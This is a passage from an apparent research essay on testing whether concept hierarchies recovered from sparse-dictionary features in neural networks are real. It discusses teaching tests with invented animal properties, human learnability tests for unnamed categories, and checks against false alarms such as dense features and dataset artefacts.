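For a tree recovered from an ordinary model, the teaching test would use real items and an invented property. To test whether a language model divides animals first by habitat or by kind, a researcher could teach it an invented property of puffins, then measure the probability it gives that property for whales and for robins. Subtracting the probabilities measured before the teaching would remove any prior preference for a particular phrase.

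Teaching the model that two animals have the property would test a higher node. If the property is taught for whales and horses and spreads mainly to seals and dogs, the model has a category of mammals. If it spreads equally to puffins and robins, whales and horses may share only the top node of the model's hierarchy, as they do in the habitat tree.

Putting the fact in a prompt would take less compute than further training, but Pythia 160M could not reliably copy a property from its prompt, and a prompt with several facts could impose its own grouping. Sobotka and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Juan Diego Rodriguez and colleagues, which found that both taxonomic relations and similarity explain how language models extend properties, so a model that extends a fact from puffins to penguins might be relying on either. Testing pairs that are similar but in different branches of the recovered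 tree, or dissimilar but in the same branch, would help tell them apart. Even then, the test would show that the model generalises as the tree predicts, and only interventions on the features would show that it uses those features to do so.

### Describing a category that has no name

Once a category has passed these tests, the easiest way to identify it is to use a name from an existing taxonomy. *NBDT* (2020), which turns an image classifier into a decision tree, labels the tree's inner nodes with names from WordNet. This makes the tree readable but hides any category that WordNet lacks.

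Human annotations can also leave most features unlabeled. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* tried to check whether features keep their meaning from one dictionary to another. It named a feature after an object in COCO, a collection of photographs with outlined objects, if at least half of the image patches on which the feature fired lay inside objects of that kind. Too few features qualified for the check to work.

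A better description would consist of the category's members, some near misses, and evidence that people can learn to tell them apart. A researcher could show people ten inputs on which the parent feature fires and ten on which it doesn't, with the second group drawn from neighbouring branches so that the task isn't trivial. People would then sort 20 new inputs, half of them members, without having to put the category into words. Someone who guessed would get 15 or more right only about 2% of the time. The same test with a familiar category such as "dog" would show how well people do when they already know the category, and a test with a random set of inputs would show how well they do when there is no category to learn.

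If people learn the category and agree on a description, as they probably would for "things with feathered wings", it is a human category that WordNet lacks. If they sort new inputs correctly but give conflicting descriptions, the category is learnable but unnamed. The chess concepts that grandmasters learned from AlphaZero come closest to a real example.

The hardest case is a category that people can't learn. Researchers could run the same test on another model, preferably one trained on different data. If that model succeeds, the category is more than noise and may be one that people don't share. If it fails too, the grouping may exist only in the first model or may not be a category at all.

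Another model's success at learning a feature isn't conclusive, because features from random networks passed similar explanation tests, and a feature that fires on a single word is easy to learn. Learnability tests should therefore include features from an untrained network, matched for how many different words they respond to. Wittenmayer and colleagues asked people to rate how consistent a feature's images were, which is a related but easier question because someone can find a set of images consistent without being able to tell which new image belongs in it.

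### False alarms

A dense feature, one that fires on a large share of inputs, can look like a very general concept. A feature that fires on 95% of all inputs will pass a 90% co-activation rule as the parent of almost every other feature, so researchers should compare each link's co-activation rate with how often the parent fires overall. This comparison would miss a meaningless feature that Cao and colleagues found and rejected with a classifier test, because it fired on only 20% of tokens. Checking whether the feature recurs across runs would probably miss it too, because it followed the main direction of variation, which should be similar in every run.

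Absorption can make a hierarchy that people share look unfamiliar, for example by placing corgis beside dogs instead of under them. Training dictionaries with several levels of sparsity should bring back some of the lost links, and the teaching test can check the rest. If the model is taught an invented property of poodles and beagles and extends it to corgis as readily as to greyhounds, it treats corgis as dogs, and the misplacement is an error in the dictionary.

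Several other false alarms have simple checks:

| False alarm | How it arises | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Shared scenes | Cows and fields appear in the same photographs | Compute co-activation on image patches, or use photographs of cows elsewhere |
| Near-copies | Two features for one concept look like parent and child | Merge features that fire on nearly the same inputs before drawing links |
| Spelling | Names that share word fragments have similar activations | Repeat the test with names that share none, or in another language |
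| A forced tree | Clustering returns a tree for items that form a ring | Compare the fit with a ring and with flat groups |
| Imposed links | The architecture decides which features fire together | Require the link to appear in dictionaries with no built-in tree |

Dataset artefacts are harder to rule out because two datasets are involved. The first is the collection of inputs used to train the dictionary. If most of its owl photographs were taken at night, an owl feature may end up below a feature for darkness. Training dictionaries on several collections and keeping only the links they share should remove most such accidents. Peng and colleagues found that pairs of dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their features. With principal components, the overlap was usually zero and at most 15%. Much of what sparse dictionaries learn therefore doesn't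 depend on the choice of collection.

A second possible source of the hierarchy is the network's own training data. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* traces hierarchical geometry to word co-occurrence, so a recovered tree also has to predict held-out data better than co-occurrence counts do before researchers credit the model with more than learning co-occurrence. Running the same inputs through an earlier checkpoint would help show when the tree appeared. But if a network applies a new fact about one member of an odd grouping to the others, calling the grouping an artefact would only mean that people would not have chosen it.
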